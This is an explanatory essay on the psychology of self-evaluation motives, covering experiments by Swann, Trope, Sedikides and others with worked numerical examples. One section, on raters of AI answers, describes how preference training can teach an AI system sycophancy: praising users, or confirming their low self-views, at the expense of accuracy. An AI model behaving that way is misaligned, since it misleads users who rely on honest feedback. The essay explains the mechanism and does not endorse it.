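# Self-enhancement, self-assessment and self-verification: what people want from feedback about themselves

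## What are the rival motives, and how can an experiment tell them apart?

Self-evaluation motives are the wishes that guide people when they look for, receive or remember information about themselves. Social psychologists usually distinguish four. Self-enhancement is the wish to see oneself more favourably, or less unfavourably, whatever one thinks of oneself now. Self-verification, called self-consistency in older papers, is the wish to have one's existing view of oneself confirmed, even when that view is negative. Self-assessment is the wish to reduce uncertainty about oneself accurately, whether the news is good or bad. Self-improvement is the wish to become better, and so to get information one can act on. All four very often lead to the same choice, so researchers spend much of their effort creating situations in which they lead to different ones.

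### An essay and its reader

Suppose a woman who believes she writes badly is about to show an essay to a reader. Her belief is a self-view, which is any belief a person holds about themselves. A self-view can be specific, like hers, or global, like a general sense of being a worthwhile person, which psychologists measure as self-esteem. The reader's verdict will have a valence, meaning it will be favourable or unfavourable to her.

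A student who thinks she writes poorly could want several things from someone reading her essay. If she wants self-enhancement, she hopes the reader will admire the essay, or at least go easy on it. If she wants self-verification, she hopes the reader will find the writing about as weak as she does, and praise will make her uneasy. If she wants self-assessment, she will look for a reader who can tell good writing from bad, so a friend who likes everything or an examiner who fails everyone would be no use to her. If she wants self-improvement, she will ask which paragraph is hard to follow and how to fix it.

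Most people will find self-verification the strangest of these motives, because it implies that people protect even a low opinion of themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, argue that people need stable self-views to function in the world. Children form self-views from the way others treat them, then use them to predict how others will behave and to decide how to act. Feedback that contradicts a firm self-view therefore suggests that the person cannot trust her own understanding of things in general. Ashokkumar and Swann cite a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost so much memory that he no longer knew who he was, and as a result could not keep up meaningful relationships. This case supports the need for some self-view, but it is weaker evidence that people need to keep a negative one. Testing that requires looking at what people choose.

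In one experiment, participants talked into a tape recorder while they chose between an evaluator who had judged them favourably and one who had judged them unfavourably. Those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable evaluator. One of them said of that evaluator's verdict, "I think that's pretty close to the way I am."

### Why praise cannot settle the question for most people

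A critical test is an experiment for which two theories predict different results. To test self-enhancement against self-verification, an experiment needs people with negative self-views, because self-enhancement would lead them to want favourable feedback and self-verification unfavourable feedback. People with positive self-views would want praise under either motive, because it both flatters them and confirms what they already think. The table shows what each motive, acting alone, would make people want.

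| | Favourable feedback | Unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive self-view** | Self-enhancement: wanted. Self-verification: wanted. | Self-enhancement: unwanted. Self-verification: unwanted. |
| **Negative self-view** | Self-enhancement: wanted. Self-verification: unwanted. | Self-enhancement: unwanted. Self-verification: wanted. |

The top row can't help decide between the theories, yet most experiments on self-enhancement have drawn mainly on people who belong in it. Swann and Bosson point out in their handbook chapter *Self and Identity* that almost all of this research used unselected participants, most of whom think well of themselves. They give the example of memory for feedback. People tend to recall praise, and psychologists had interpreted this as self-enhancement. But when researchers measured participants' self-views, only those with positive self-views recalled more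 praise, while those with negative ones recalled more criticism.

An experimenter looks for two patterns in the table, a main effect and an interaction. A main effect is the difference that one factor makes, averaged over the other factor. If people want favourable feedback more than unfavourable feedback, averaged over both rows, there is a main effect of valence, which indicates self-enhancement. An interaction exists when the difference that one factor makes depends on the other. If the preference for favourable feedback is stronger among people with positive self-views than among people with negative ones, valence interacts with self-view, which indicates self-verification.

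Suppose that equal numbers of people with positive and negative self-views rate, from 0 to 10, how much they want to read a favourable and an unfavourable evaluation of themselves. The main effect is the average rating for the favourable evaluation minus the average rating for the unfavourable one. The interaction is that difference among people with positive self-views minus the same difference among people with negative self-views.

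| Motive at work | Positive self-view: praise, criticism | Negative self-view: praise, criticism | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement only | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Self-verification only | 8, 4 | 4, 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 9, 3 | 7, 5 | 4 | 4 |

An experimenter who doesn't measure self-views can mistake self-verification for self-enhancement. If all participants give the ratings in the self-verification row, and seven in ten have positive self-views, roughly the share that Swann and Bosson report, the average rating is 6.8 for praise and 5.2 for criticism. The experimenter would see a preference for praise and attribute it to self-enhancement, although nobody in this invented sample has that motive.

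The row for both motives describes the most likely case, in which people with negative self-views still prefer praise, but less strongly than people with positive self-views do. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, a review of the critical tests, count such a result as evidence for both theories. This is a generous standard for self-verification, whose most striking claim is that people who think badly of themselves prefer to hear bad things. Kwang and Swann defend the standard by arguing that self-verification depends on the match between feedback and self-view, and feedback can be too positive as well as too negative. They cite a study of married couples in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who judged them negatively or extremely positively. The defense is reasonable, but an interaction alone does not show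 that people with low opinions of themselves want criticism. That would take the pattern in the bottom row of the table.

### What makes a test fair

To test the two theories, a study has to give both praise and criticism to people with positive self-views and to people with negative ones. The self-view and the feedback also have to concern the same thing. Kwang and Swann excluded an experiment that measured participants' views of their social skills and then their predictions about a spatial task, because the theory doesn't specify how people's views of their social skills should affect their response to feedback on spatial ability. Similarly, the essay writer's general self-esteem would be a poor guide to the feedback she wants on her prose.

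An experiment must also separate negative evaluation from rejection. An evaluator who thinks little of a participant's social skills may not want to meet her, so if she avoids that evaluator, she may be avoiding rejection. Kwang and Swann dropped one study for mixing the two, arguing that a person who is rejected also loses any later confirmation from the evaluator. The argument is reasonable, but it also reduces the range of findings that critics can use to refute self-verification theory.

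Experimenters also have to fix the topic of the feedback. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, found that people with low self-esteem, like those with high self-esteem, preferred feedback about the qualities they liked in themselves. The woman with the essay may think that she draws well. If she can choose the topic, she can ask about her drawings and get feedback that is both pleasant and confirming, and the experimenter can't tell which of the two she wanted.

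The psychologists who set these conditions are not neutral. William Swann, of the University of Texas at Austin, formulated self-verification theory in 1983 and is an author of all the works named so far. He and Bosson defend the theory and also doubt that self-enhancement is a basic motive at all. They suggest that praise is like paper money: people value it as a sign that others accept them or that they are competent, and what they want is the acceptance and competence. If they are right, a main effect of valence would still be real, but it would need a different explanation.

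### Why self-assessment needs another design

The two-by-two table does not distinguish people who want the truth about themselves from people who want their self-view confirmed. The participant who chose the critic because the critic's verdict seemed close to the way he was may have wanted confirmation, or he may have wanted an accurate judge and had only his own opinion of himself to go by. Swann, Pelham and Krull themselves describe self-verification as seeking "subjectively accurate" feedback. Either motive could produce an interaction between valence and self-view.

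Unlike the other motives, self-assessment makes people care about how much feedback can reveal. Diagnosticity is how well a task, question or piece of feedback separates people who have a trait from people who lack it. A test is highly diagnostic of writing ability if most good writers pass it and most poor writers fail, but not if both groups pass at nearly the same rate, even if people enjoy passing it. To isolate self-assessment, an experimenter has to vary diagnosticity while holding the chance of good news constant, then vary the chance of good news while holding diagnosticity constant.

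Suppose the woman thinks she is equally likely to be a good writer or a poor one. An experimenter offers her four tests (the figures are again invented).

| Test | Good writers who pass | Poor writers who pass | Her chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, diagnostic | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Easy, undiagnostic | 77% | 73% | 75% |
| Hard, diagnostic | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| Hard, undiagnostic | 27% | 23% | 25% |

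The two easy tests are equally likely to give her a pass, so a person who only wanted to pass would have no reason to prefer one to the other. But she would learn much more from the diagnostic one. Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability after new evidence, shows how much more. If 100 good and 100 poor writers took the easy diagnostic test, 50 would fail, and only 5 of those would be good writers. So if she fails it, her estimate of the probability that she is a good writer should fall from 50% to 10%. If she fails the easy undiagnostic test, the estimate should fall only to 46%. Someone motivated by self-assessment should choose the diagnostic test of each pair, including the hard pair, where she will probably fail. Someone who only wants good news should choose the easy tests and not care whether they are diagnostic.

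Self-assessment appears here as a main effect of diagnosticity, and the wish for good news as a main effect of difficulty. Diagnosticity and difficulty can also interact. If people wanted the diagnostic test only when they expected to pass it, that would suggest they wanted flattering proof more than knowledge.

Self-verification plays no part in this example, because a woman who is evenly divided about her writing has no settled opinion to confirm. Swann and Bosson hold that self-assessment governs the self-views people are unsure of, and self-verification the ones they are sure of. They consider this a serious limit on self-assessment, because people tend to be sure about the qualities they care about most. They concede, however, that the relative strength of self-assessment remains an open question.

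### Where the theories come from

*Self Evaluation*, a review chapter, traces self-enhancement to the Epicureans, self-verification to the Skeptics, self-assessment to Socratic philosophy and self-improvement to thinkers such as Aristotle who stressed growth. In modern psychology, Kwang and Swann trace self-enhancement theory to Gordon Allport, who asserted in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. Self-verification theory descends from Prescott Lecky's *Self-Consistency*, published in 1945, four years after his death. According to Velleman (2009), in *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, Lecky derived every other motive from the need to keep a coherent picture of the world, with oneself at its centre: "In a world which is incomprehensible, no one can feel secure."

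Lecky described an intelligent pupil who keeps misspelling words despite years of extra lessons because he once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller and now has to be true to it. Velleman, in *Self to Self*, thinks Lecky overstated this, since many things can make a person spell badly, but hopes as a philosopher that the motive to be true to one's self-image is at least one of the causes.

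Research on self-assessment began with Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities, and that mistakes about these can be punishing or even fatal. He had already written about how people establish that their beliefs are correct. According to the National Academies Press' *Leon Festinger*, he extended this work to abilities with experiments indicating that people settle such questions socially. J. Sidney Shrauger's 1975 review compared self-enhancement with self-consistency across the studies of the day. In Kwang and Swann's summary, he found that self-enhancement influenced how people felt about feedback but not what they thought of it. *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) later tested this difference between feelings and thoughts directly.

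### Raters of AI answers

These motives also matter for AI systems that learn from human judgements. Developers collect preference data, in which people rate AI answers or choose between them, and use it to train a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The data record which answer a rater chose, but usually not why. Suppose the woman with the essay chooses between a reply that praises it and a reply that agrees with her low opinion of it. Either choice could reward sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A system trained on ratings that came from self-enhancement would learn to praise everyone, while one trained on ratings that came from self-verification would learn to praise confident people and find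 fault with people who doubt themselves.

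## Do people choose tasks that will show them their true ability?

The classic evidence that people want the truth about themselves comes from experiments on how they choose between easy and hard tasks. The psychologist Yaacov Trope, who ran the first of these, was arguing against an older theory that people choose tasks for the pride of succeeding at them.

### Pride, shame and the even chance

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that how much a person wants to attempt a task is the product of three things: how much the person cares about achievement in general, how likely success seems, and how much pride success would bring. People take less pride in doing something easy, so Atkinson assumed that if the chance of success is P, the pride is worth 1 − P. For any one person, the attraction of a task then varies with P × (1 − P). This value is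 0.09 when the chance of success is 90% or 10%, and it is highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. People who care about achievement should therefore choose tasks of middling difficulty.

Atkinson treated failure the same way. Failing at an easy task is more humiliating than failing at a nearly impossible one, so he set the shame of failure at P. Multiplying that by the chance of failing, 1 − P, gives the same curve, so dread is also greatest at even odds. People whose fear of failure outweighs their wish to achieve would rather attempt nothing. If they have to pick something, Atkinson expected them to choose either a task so easy that they can hardly fail or one so hard that nobody could blame them for failing.

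He had some evidence for both halves of the theory. The psychologist David McClelland let five-year-olds throw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Children with a strong achievement motive tended to throw from a moderate distance, while the others more often stood right over the peg or so far back that they had almost no chance of success. In another study, students about to sit a final exam named the grade they would settle for if they could skip it. Those who named a grade toward the middle of the range they thought possible scored higher on achievement motivation than those who named one near either end.

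The children who cared most about achievement, however, favoured distances with about a one in three chance of success, rather than the even chance Atkinson's formula implies. Atkinson suggested that a strong achievement motive makes people overrate their chances, so that one in three seems even to them. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless someone separately measures how good people think their chances are.

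### Trope's rival account

Trope proposed in 1975 that people choose tasks to reduce their uncertainty about their own abilities. According to *Self-evaluation of abilities* (Fukada and Koshi, 1988), a Japanese review of this research, he made three predictions. People should prefer highly diagnostic tasks, which give clear information about ability. They should do so whether the task would reveal high or low ability, as long as their self-esteem is not at stake. They should also prefer tasks that measure abilities they are unsure of to tasks that measure abilities they already know about. Trope granted that bad news could lower self-esteem for a while, but he thought accuracy was beneficial in the longer run because people who know their abilities will choose tasks that suit them, avoid needless blows to their self-esteem and develop their talents.

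For ordinary tasks, Trope's theory and Atkinson's usually lead to the same prediction. Suppose half of a group is able and half is not. If 90% of the whole group passes a test, then at least 80% of the less able must have passed it, so the test can't separate the two halves very well. If 50% pass, they could be exactly the able half. Tests of medium difficulty can therefore be the most diagnostic, and a person who chooses one may want either pride or information. Trope thought this coincidence explained the success of Atkinson's theory.

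Trope and Brickman (1975), in *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, varied difficulty and diagnosticity independently. They offered 120 male undergraduates three tests, with stated success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. They described the tests as measures of "integrative orientation", an ability to draw new information from known facts that ordinary intelligence tests supposedly miss. Students had reason to be curious about such an ability and little reason to fear learning how much of it they had. The experimenters set each test's diagnosticity by also stating separate success rates for people of high and low ability, for example 70% for both groups, or 70% for the high-ability group and 30% for the low-ability group. The students then said how many of each test's 16 items they would like to do, and which test they would choose if they had to complete one.

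When the 50% test was the diagnostic one, students preferred it to the others, as both theories predict. But when the 30% and 70% tests were the diagnostic ones, students preferred those to the 50% test, which Atkinson's formula can't explain. Trope and Brickman concluded that preference among such tasks depends mainly on how diagnostic they are.

This was a strong result, but Trope's theory does not explain everything that Atkinson's does. Atkinson and his colleagues had also offered people bets with the same expected value, ranging from a certain 30 cents to a one-in-six chance of $1.80. People with a strong achievement motive took the bets with middling odds more often than people with a weak one. A game of chance teaches people nothing about their ability, so the wish for information can't explain this difference.

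### Sohn's objections

In *The empirical base of Trope's position on achievement-task choice*, a critique in *Motivation and Emotion*, Sohn (1984) focused on Trope's two 1975 papers because they contained the most critical tests of Trope's theory. Sohn argued that the papers were too logically flawed to support their intended conclusions.

Sohn objected, among other things, that Trope's undiagnostic tests are logically impossible, because if skilled and unskilled people do equally well at something, it isn't a test of that skill. The objection is fair when a test doesn't separate the two groups at all. A student who reads that 70% of both groups succeed may conclude that the test has nothing to do with integrative orientation, and avoid it because it seems irrelevant rather than uninformative. But tests that separate people weakly are common, and Trope's later experiments used several degrees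 of diagnosticity, so the objection applies less to them.

Sohn also argued that the choice Trope gave people was too unlike the choices they make in life. This seems to me the more serious problem, because hardly anyone choosing a course or a job knows how often able and less able people succeed at it. Trope and Brickman gave their participants those figures, and the participants may have used them because they had little else to go on. The experiment shows that people will use information about diagnosticity when they are given it, but not that they look for it.

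Finally, Sohn accused Trope of seriously misinterpreting Atkinson, who expected only some people to prefer middling difficulty and thought those afraid of failing would choose very easy or very hard tasks. If many of the undergraduates were afraid of failing, a preference for the 30% and 70% tests would not by itself refute him. But fearful students should have chosen the extremes whichever tests were diagnostic, and Trope and Brickman's students changed their choices when the diagnosticity changed. Fukada and Koshi also report that Trope found in 1980 that diagnosticity mattered more clearly to people with high achievement motivation than to people with low. Atkinson would expect the highly motivated people to care most about even odds.

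### Do people test the abilities they are unsure of?

A 1982 experiment by Trope and Ben-Yair, which Fukada and Koshi describe, answers part of the complaint about realism that Sohn made two years later. The experimenters made participants unsure of an ability by showing them an inconsistent set of results, and gave them no figures on how often able people pass.

Cadets at a military academy took two tests of 18 items each, one of analytic ability and one of mental flexibility. The experimenters told them that the two abilities were unrelated and that no ordinary academic or intelligence test measured them, and promised to keep the results from their teachers. The experimenters then gave the cadets false results. To leave a cadet fairly certain about an ability, they reported that 15 or 16 of the answers indicated medium ability, one or two low and one or two high. To leave a cadet uncertain,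 they reported an almost even spread, with five or six answers indicating low ability, six or seven medium and five or six high.

In another room, a second experimenter asked each cadet to put together a new 20-item test from the two kinds of item, in any proportion. The less certain cadets were about an ability, the more items they chose that measured it. When they had to pick just one kind, cadets who were surer of one ability than the other chose the items that measured the less certain one.

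Both sets of false results centred on medium ability, so a cadet who wanted good news had no obvious reason to prefer one kind of item. Self-verification doesn't easily explain the result either, because the cadets turned away from the ability on which they had a firmer view to confirm. The result is still compatible with Swann and Bosson's claim that self-assessment governs the self-views people are unsure of, because the cadets had only just heard of these abilities.

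Atkinson and Trope can explain equally well why people lose interest in a task after repeated success. Atkinson expected this because people take no pride in doing something they are certain to succeed at, while Trope would expect it because they have nothing left to learn from the task.

### Good news and bad news of equal size

The cadets did not have to choose between learning the truth about themselves and being flattered. To create that choice, an experimenter has to separate what a person would learn by succeeding from what she would learn by failing.

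Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she has high ability in some field. She can take test E, which 50% of able people and 10% of less able people pass, or test F, which 90% of able people and 50% of less able people pass. If 100 able and 100 less able people take test E, 60 will pass, and 50 of those 60 will be able, so a pass should raise her estimate from 50% to 83%. Of the 140 who fail, 50 will be able, so a failure should lower it to 36%. On test F, 140 people will pass and 90 of them will be able, so a pass should raise her estimate only to 64%. But 60 will fail and 10 of them will be able, so a failure should lower it to 17%.

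On test E, success is highly diagnostic and failure is not, while the reverse is true on test F. The table also includes tests G and H, which I constructed by combining the possible results of E and F.

| Test | Able people who pass | Less able people who pass | Her chance of passing | Her belief after passing | Her belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: only success is highly diagnostic | 50% | 10% | 30% | 83% | 36% |
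| F: only failure is highly diagnostic | 90% | 50% | 70% | 64% | 17% |
| G: both are highly diagnostic | 83% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| H: neither is highly diagnostic | 64% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 36% |

Tests E and F are equally informative because they are mirror images of each other. Each will move her belief by 20 percentage points on average, but the expected change is zero because the possible rises and falls cancel out. Test E has a 30% chance of raising her belief by 33 points and a 70% chance of lowering it by 14, so the expected rise and the expected fall are both about 10 points. Test F has a 70% chance of raising it by 14 points and a 30% chance of lowering it by 33. The expected change is zero for any test, provided that she updates her belief consistently, because if she expected a test to raise her opinion of herself, she should have raised it already.

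So a person who wanted only the truth would be indifferent between E and F, and a preference for either must come from something else. A self-enhancer would be indifferent too if her pleasure rose in proportion to her opinion of herself. Even if she believed every success and ignored every failure, she would gain 10 points on average from either test. To prefer E, she must especially fear a large fall or especially want a large rise. If she just likes passing tests, she should prefer F.

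Psychologists usually treat choosing E as self-enhancing. Gregg, Sedikides and Gebauer (2011) argue in *Dynamics of Identity* that protecting one's view of oneself is more urgent than improving it. This supports the usual interpretation, because failing E can't lower the woman's view of herself very much. Choosing E over G would be the clearest sign of self-protection. Passing either test would be equally good news, but she would learn much more from failing G, so by choosing E she would be giving up knowledge to avoid a blow to her view of herself.

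### Who avoids finding out?

Trope distinguished these four kinds of task in 1979. In 1980 he tested whether people value information about low ability as much as information about high ability. According to Fukada and Koshi, he presented students with nine versions of a game of hand-eye coordination, telling them he was studying consumers' attitudes to games. Players used a handle to stay on a moving target, and their score was the time they spent on target in two minutes. For each version, a diagram showed the highest and lowest scores of skilled and unskilled players. A high score revealed more when the two ranges overlapped less at the top, and a low score revealed more when they overlapped less at the bottom. Trope used three levels of overlap at each end, which gave the nine versions.

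Students wanted to play a version more when its high scores were more diagnostic, and also when its low scores were. Someone concerned only with self-protection should have avoided versions in which a low score exposed a lack of skill. But Fukada and Koshi point out that the students did not expect to play the game, or to take the tests in Trope and Brickman's experiment, and that their self-esteem did not depend on these abilities. With so little at stake, they could easily say they wanted to know the truth.

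Strube and Roemmele (1985), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, studied a more sensitive subject, cognitive ability. They offered people four forms of a test, which matched the four rows of the table, and compared people of high and low self-esteem who did or did not tend to use self-protective strategies. People who were not self-protective preferred the form like G, on which both success and failure were diagnostic, even if their self-esteem was low. People who had low self-esteem and were self-protective preferred the form like E, on which success could show high ability but failure would show little.

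Strube and Roemmele had expected everyone with high self-esteem to choose the most informative form, but those who were also self-protective showed no clear preference between G and E. Low self-esteem alone was not enough to stop people from seeking the truth about their ability. Self-protectiveness affected the choice in both groups, and more strongly among people with low self-esteem.

None of the groups preferred the form like F, which could have given people with low self-esteem convincing proof of their doubts. This is only weak evidence against self-verification, however, because a person with low self-esteem may still think she is clever.

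In 1986 Strube and four colleagues presented the task as a test of general cognitive ability, which students care about, and told participants in advance that they would really take it. Fukada and Koshi report that participants still preferred tests on which success would reveal high ability and tests on which failure would reveal low ability, and that they liked tests that did both best. This is probably the most convincing of the later experiments, because these two changes made it harder to choose honestly than it had been for Trope's students.

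It also found some signs of self-protection. Among people who chose a test that could not reveal low ability, about half did not think the test was diagnostic, so they presumably knew they were giving up information about themselves. The other half thought it was diagnostic and may have believed they were seeking the truth. Participants also chose easier tests when success was highly diagnostic than when it was not. This could reflect a wish for flattering proof, but it could also reflect truth seeking, because if only a pass reveals much, an easier test gives a better chance of a revealing result.

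Each of these experiments changed the ability, the people or the stakes from the 1975 experiment, and diagnosticity mattered each time, so Trope and Brickman's finding probably did not depend on the one invented ability they used. It is harder to say how strong the preference is outside the laboratory or how many people share it. In 1987 Strube and three other colleagues found that people with a Type A personality, who tend to be competitive and impatient, were more likely than others to choose items that tested an ability they were unsure of. Gregg and colleagues use Trope's work as their example of people caring more about diagnosticity than about good news, but they claim only that this happens sometimes, and that self-enhancement and self-verification are stronger at other times. People's interest in bad news about an ability also depends on whether they think they can change it, which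 a later section discusses.

### Spoiling the test

People who can't choose their test can still make it less diagnostic by creating an obstacle to their own performance in advance, which psychologists call self-handicapping. A student who drinks the night before an exam can blame the drink if she fails, and if she passes she can take extra credit for doing so despite it. This makes the exam something like test E.

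Steven Berglas and Edward Jones demonstrated this in a 1978 experiment that Fukada and Koshi also describe. Students thought they were in a study of how drugs affect intellectual performance. The experimenters told all of them that they had done very well on a set of problems. This matched some students' own sense of how they had done, but others had worked on problems so hard that the high score seemed like luck. Before a second set of problems, each student chose between a drug that supposedly improved performance and one that supposedly impaired it. The students who could not account for their success chose the impairing drug more often.

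This result fits poorly with Trope's account. The students had just received a flattering result that they did not trust, and a second test could have resolved their uncertainty. The cadets in Trope and Ben-Yair's experiment responded to uncertainty by asking for more items on the ability they were unsure of. One difference is that the cadets had little to lose because their results had been middling, while the students risked falling short of their earlier high score.

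Another difference may be who would see the results. Berglas and Jones found the same pattern whether or not students thought the experimenters would learn how they had done, but Kolditz and Arkin suspected that Berglas and Jones's private condition was not private enough. In 1982 they had some students choose the drug while the experimenter was out of the room, and then post their answers to the second test to the research institute. Students chose the impairing drug most often when the experimenter would know both which drug they had taken and how they had scored. Much self-handicapping therefore seems to protect a person's reputation rather than her opinion of herself. The cadets were promised that their teachers would never see their scores, which may be one reason they were so willing to find out.

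## When people question themselves, do they look for truth, praise or confirmation?

In Trope's experiments, someone else wrote and marked the test. When people question themselves, they choose the questions and supply the answers. The social psychologist Constantine Sedikides (1993), in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, used this kind of self-questioning to compare self-assessment, self-enhancement and self-verification in a single task.

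### Setting oneself a test

Sedikides had people consider whether they possessed various personality traits, some positive and some negative. Some traits were central, meaning that people see them as important to who they are and as descriptive of themselves, and others were peripheral. A negative trait such as "unkind" can be central too, in the sense that most people care a great deal about not being unkind and feel sure that the word doesn't describe them.

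For each kind of trait, participants chose the questions they would be most likely to ask themselves to find out whether they had the trait, then answered them yes or no. The questions differed in diagnosticity and in confirmation value, which is how strongly a question confirms that a person has the trait.

Suppose a man thinks he is as likely to be kind as unkind, and can ask himself either "Would I give up a free Saturday to help a neighbour move house?" or "Do I thank people who hold a door open for me?" In this invented example, 80% of kind people and 20% of unkind people could truthfully answer yes to the first question. For the second question, the figures are 90% and 85%. A truthful yes about the Saturday should raise his estimate that he is kind from 50% to 80%, and a truthful no should lower it to 20%. A truthful yes about the door should raise it only to 51%, and a truthful no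 should lower it to 40%.

A question's confirmation value is how strongly a yes would show that someone has the trait. If the man asked whether he had ever given a stranger a month's wages, a yes would be excellent evidence of kindness, but a no would mean very little because most kind people haven't done it either. Test E in the previous section was similar, since success revealed a lot and failure revealed little.

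If the man wants the truth, he will ask about the Saturday. He will ask equally searching questions when the trait is unkindness, and he will ask most about the traits he is least sure of, which are usually peripheral to how he sees himself.

If he wants to think well of himself, he will also ask about the Saturday, but for a different reason. Nobody checks his answer, so he can expect to say yes, and that yes would flatter him much more than a yes about doors. Trope's participants couldn't decide to pass in this way. When the trait is unkindness, he should prefer a harmless question, such as whether he sometimes forgets birthdays, to a revealing one, such as whether he enjoys seeing a colleague humiliated.

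The prediction about unkindness is less secure than the one about kindness. A man who is confident that he isn't unkind could ask himself the revealing question and enjoy the proof. He will avoid it only if he fears a yes more than he looks forward to a no, so the prediction depends on self-protection, as the choice of test E over test G did.

If people want confirmation, the questions they ask themselves should depend on what they already believe about themselves. Sedikides, however, defined self-verification as the pursuit of highly certain self-knowledge. People are surer of their central traits than of their peripheral ones, so he expected those seeking self-verification to ask more about their central traits, whether good or bad.

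| Motive | Questions chosen | Traits of most interest | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Diagnostic ones, for good and bad traits alike | Peripheral, because people are less sure of them | Whatever is true |
| Self-enhancement | Diagnostic ones for good traits, undiagnostic ones for bad traits | Central, because more is at stake | Yes for good traits, no for bad traits |
| Self-verification | Ones that will confirm what the person already thinks | Central, because people are surer of them | Whatever fits the existing self-view |

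### Better questions about good traits

Participants chose more diagnostic questions about their central positive traits than about their central negative ones, and they said yes more often to questions about the positive ones. Both results fit self-enhancement. Overall, they chose more questions about central traits than about peripheral ones, which Sedikides took to mean that self-verification was stronger than self-assessment. He concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest of the three motives, followed by self-verification.

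The answers are weak evidence for this ranking, because a student who is kind and knows it will say yes to questions about kindness under any of the three motives. The choice of questions is more informative, because a person who wanted only the truth would have no reason to make the questions about kindness more searching than those about unkindness. This result therefore counts against self-assessment as the leading motive.

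The preference for central traits is harder to interpret, because central traits are more important to people as well as more certain. Someone may skip a question about a peripheral trait because she doesn't care about it, rather than because she prefers questions whose answers she already knows. When Trope and Ben-Yair varied certainty but not importance, their cadets asked for more items on the ability they were less sure of. Sedikides's finding that self-assessment ranked last is therefore less convincing than his finding that it did not outrank self-enhancement.

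### What participants already thought of themselves

Kwang and Swann objected to the ranking of self-enhancement above self-verification. They complained that some of the most prominent reviewers in the field cited this one article as definitive proof that self-enhancement overrides other motives. They pointed out that five of its six experiments did not measure what participants thought of themselves beforehand, and so could not distinguish self-enhancement from self-verification.

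Centrality can't replace the missing measurement, because a trait that is central for the average student may not be central for a particular student, or may have the opposite meaning for her. A student who has long thought herself unkind would confirm her self-view by choosing a searching question about unkindness and answering yes. In these five experiments, the average would hide her choices because most participants think they are kind.

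Sedikides had conceded in the article that an adequate test of self-verification would require that people's "preexisting (both positive and negative) self-conceptions be at stake". Kwang and Swann therefore treated the five experiments as irrelevant to the dispute and looked instead at the one in which he had measured self-views.

They expressed its results as effect sizes, using r, which runs from 0 for no effect to 1 for a perfect one. An r of about .1 is small and one of about .3 is moderate. Self-enhancement, the main effect of valence, had an r of .50. Self-verification, the interaction between valence and self-view, had an r of .46. Kwang and Swann called the experiment "absolutely inconclusive" about which motive was stronger, and they were right, because an experiment of ordinary size can't distinguish two effects that close together. It does suggest that both motives were strong.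 The large effect for self-verification is also notable because the experimenter had no stake in finding it, and this was the one experiment that tested it properly.

Sedikides's position still has support beyond this one comparison. Participants wanted searching questions about kindness more than about unkindness, which self-verification doesn't easily explain, even if they all thought well of themselves. A man who is sure he is kind could confirm this by asking whether he enjoys seeing colleagues humiliated, and answering no, so he should want searching questions about both traits equally. A defender of self-verification would have to add that people find a yes more confirming than a no. That is plausible, but these experiments weren't designed to test it.

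Kwang and Swann expect people to stop seeking confirmation when it might put a relationship at risk, but people who question themselves run no such risk. If self-verification were the stronger motive whenever rejection is not a concern, self-questioning should also have been a good setting in which to see that.

Another reply is that people who accept unflattering information about themselves may not want it. Someone who has long thought herself dull may be unable to believe a compliment on her wit, and may choose a harsher description because it is the only credible one. On this view, she wants praise as much as anyone else but can't accept praise she doesn't believe. The experiment with r = .46 can't rule this out, because an interaction between self-view and valence would appear either way.

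Sedikides kept to this order in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* (2004), where he, Skowronski and Gaertner judged from the existing data that people's wishes to raise and to protect their view of themselves are both stronger than self-assessment or self-verification. The order describes an average, and individuals may differ from it. In *Quantifying self-motives* (2011), Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides used five samples to try to measure how much people differ in the strength of each motive.

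The 1993 experiments are good evidence that people ask themselves more searching questions about their good traits than about their bad ones, but they don't reliably show that this tendency is stronger than the wish for confirmation.

### From whether to why

Sedikides's participants were asking whether they had a trait. In *The Why's the Limit* (2007), Sedikides, Horton and Gregg examined what happens when people ask why. They distinguished descriptive introspection, in which a person considers whether or how far she has a trait ("Am I honest?"), from explanatory introspection, in which she considers why she might or might not have it ("Why might I be honest, or not?").

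They had some reason to expect that explaining would be less flattering. Earlier researchers had found that people who write down their reasons for liking something often change their attitude to it, at least for a while, because the reasons that come to mind are not the ones that produced the liking. Others had found that people who explain how an event might happen come to think it more likely, but that this bias shrinks if they also explain how the opposite might happen. Sedikides and colleagues combined these procedures by having people write reasons on both sides. Asking a person only for reasons why she is honest might well have made her think she was more honest.

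The first step was to find traits that students regarded as central. Sixty-five undergraduates at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill rated 24 adjectives, made up of 12 pairs of opposites, on how well each described them, how positive it was and how important it was to have. Three pairs were rated near the extremes on all three measures: honest and dishonest, kind and unkind, and trustworthy and untrustworthy.

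In the first experiment, 88 students either wrote down reasons why they might or might not have three of these traits, or listed uses for a spoon, a brick and a briefcase. Half of each group worked on positive traits or uses, and half on negative ones. To encourage frankness, the experimenters let students keep what they had written. Everyone then rated how much they had the three traits, from 1 ("not at all") to 15 ("very much").

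Students who had listed uses for objects rated themselves 13.09 on average for the positive traits, compared with 12.20 for those who had explained themselves. For the negative traits the averages were 3.03 and 3.68, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The gap between positive and negative ratings was therefore about 15% smaller among students who had explained themselves, at about 8.5 points compared with 10.1. Explaining themselves made the students a little more modest, but they still thought they were very honest, kind and trustworthy.

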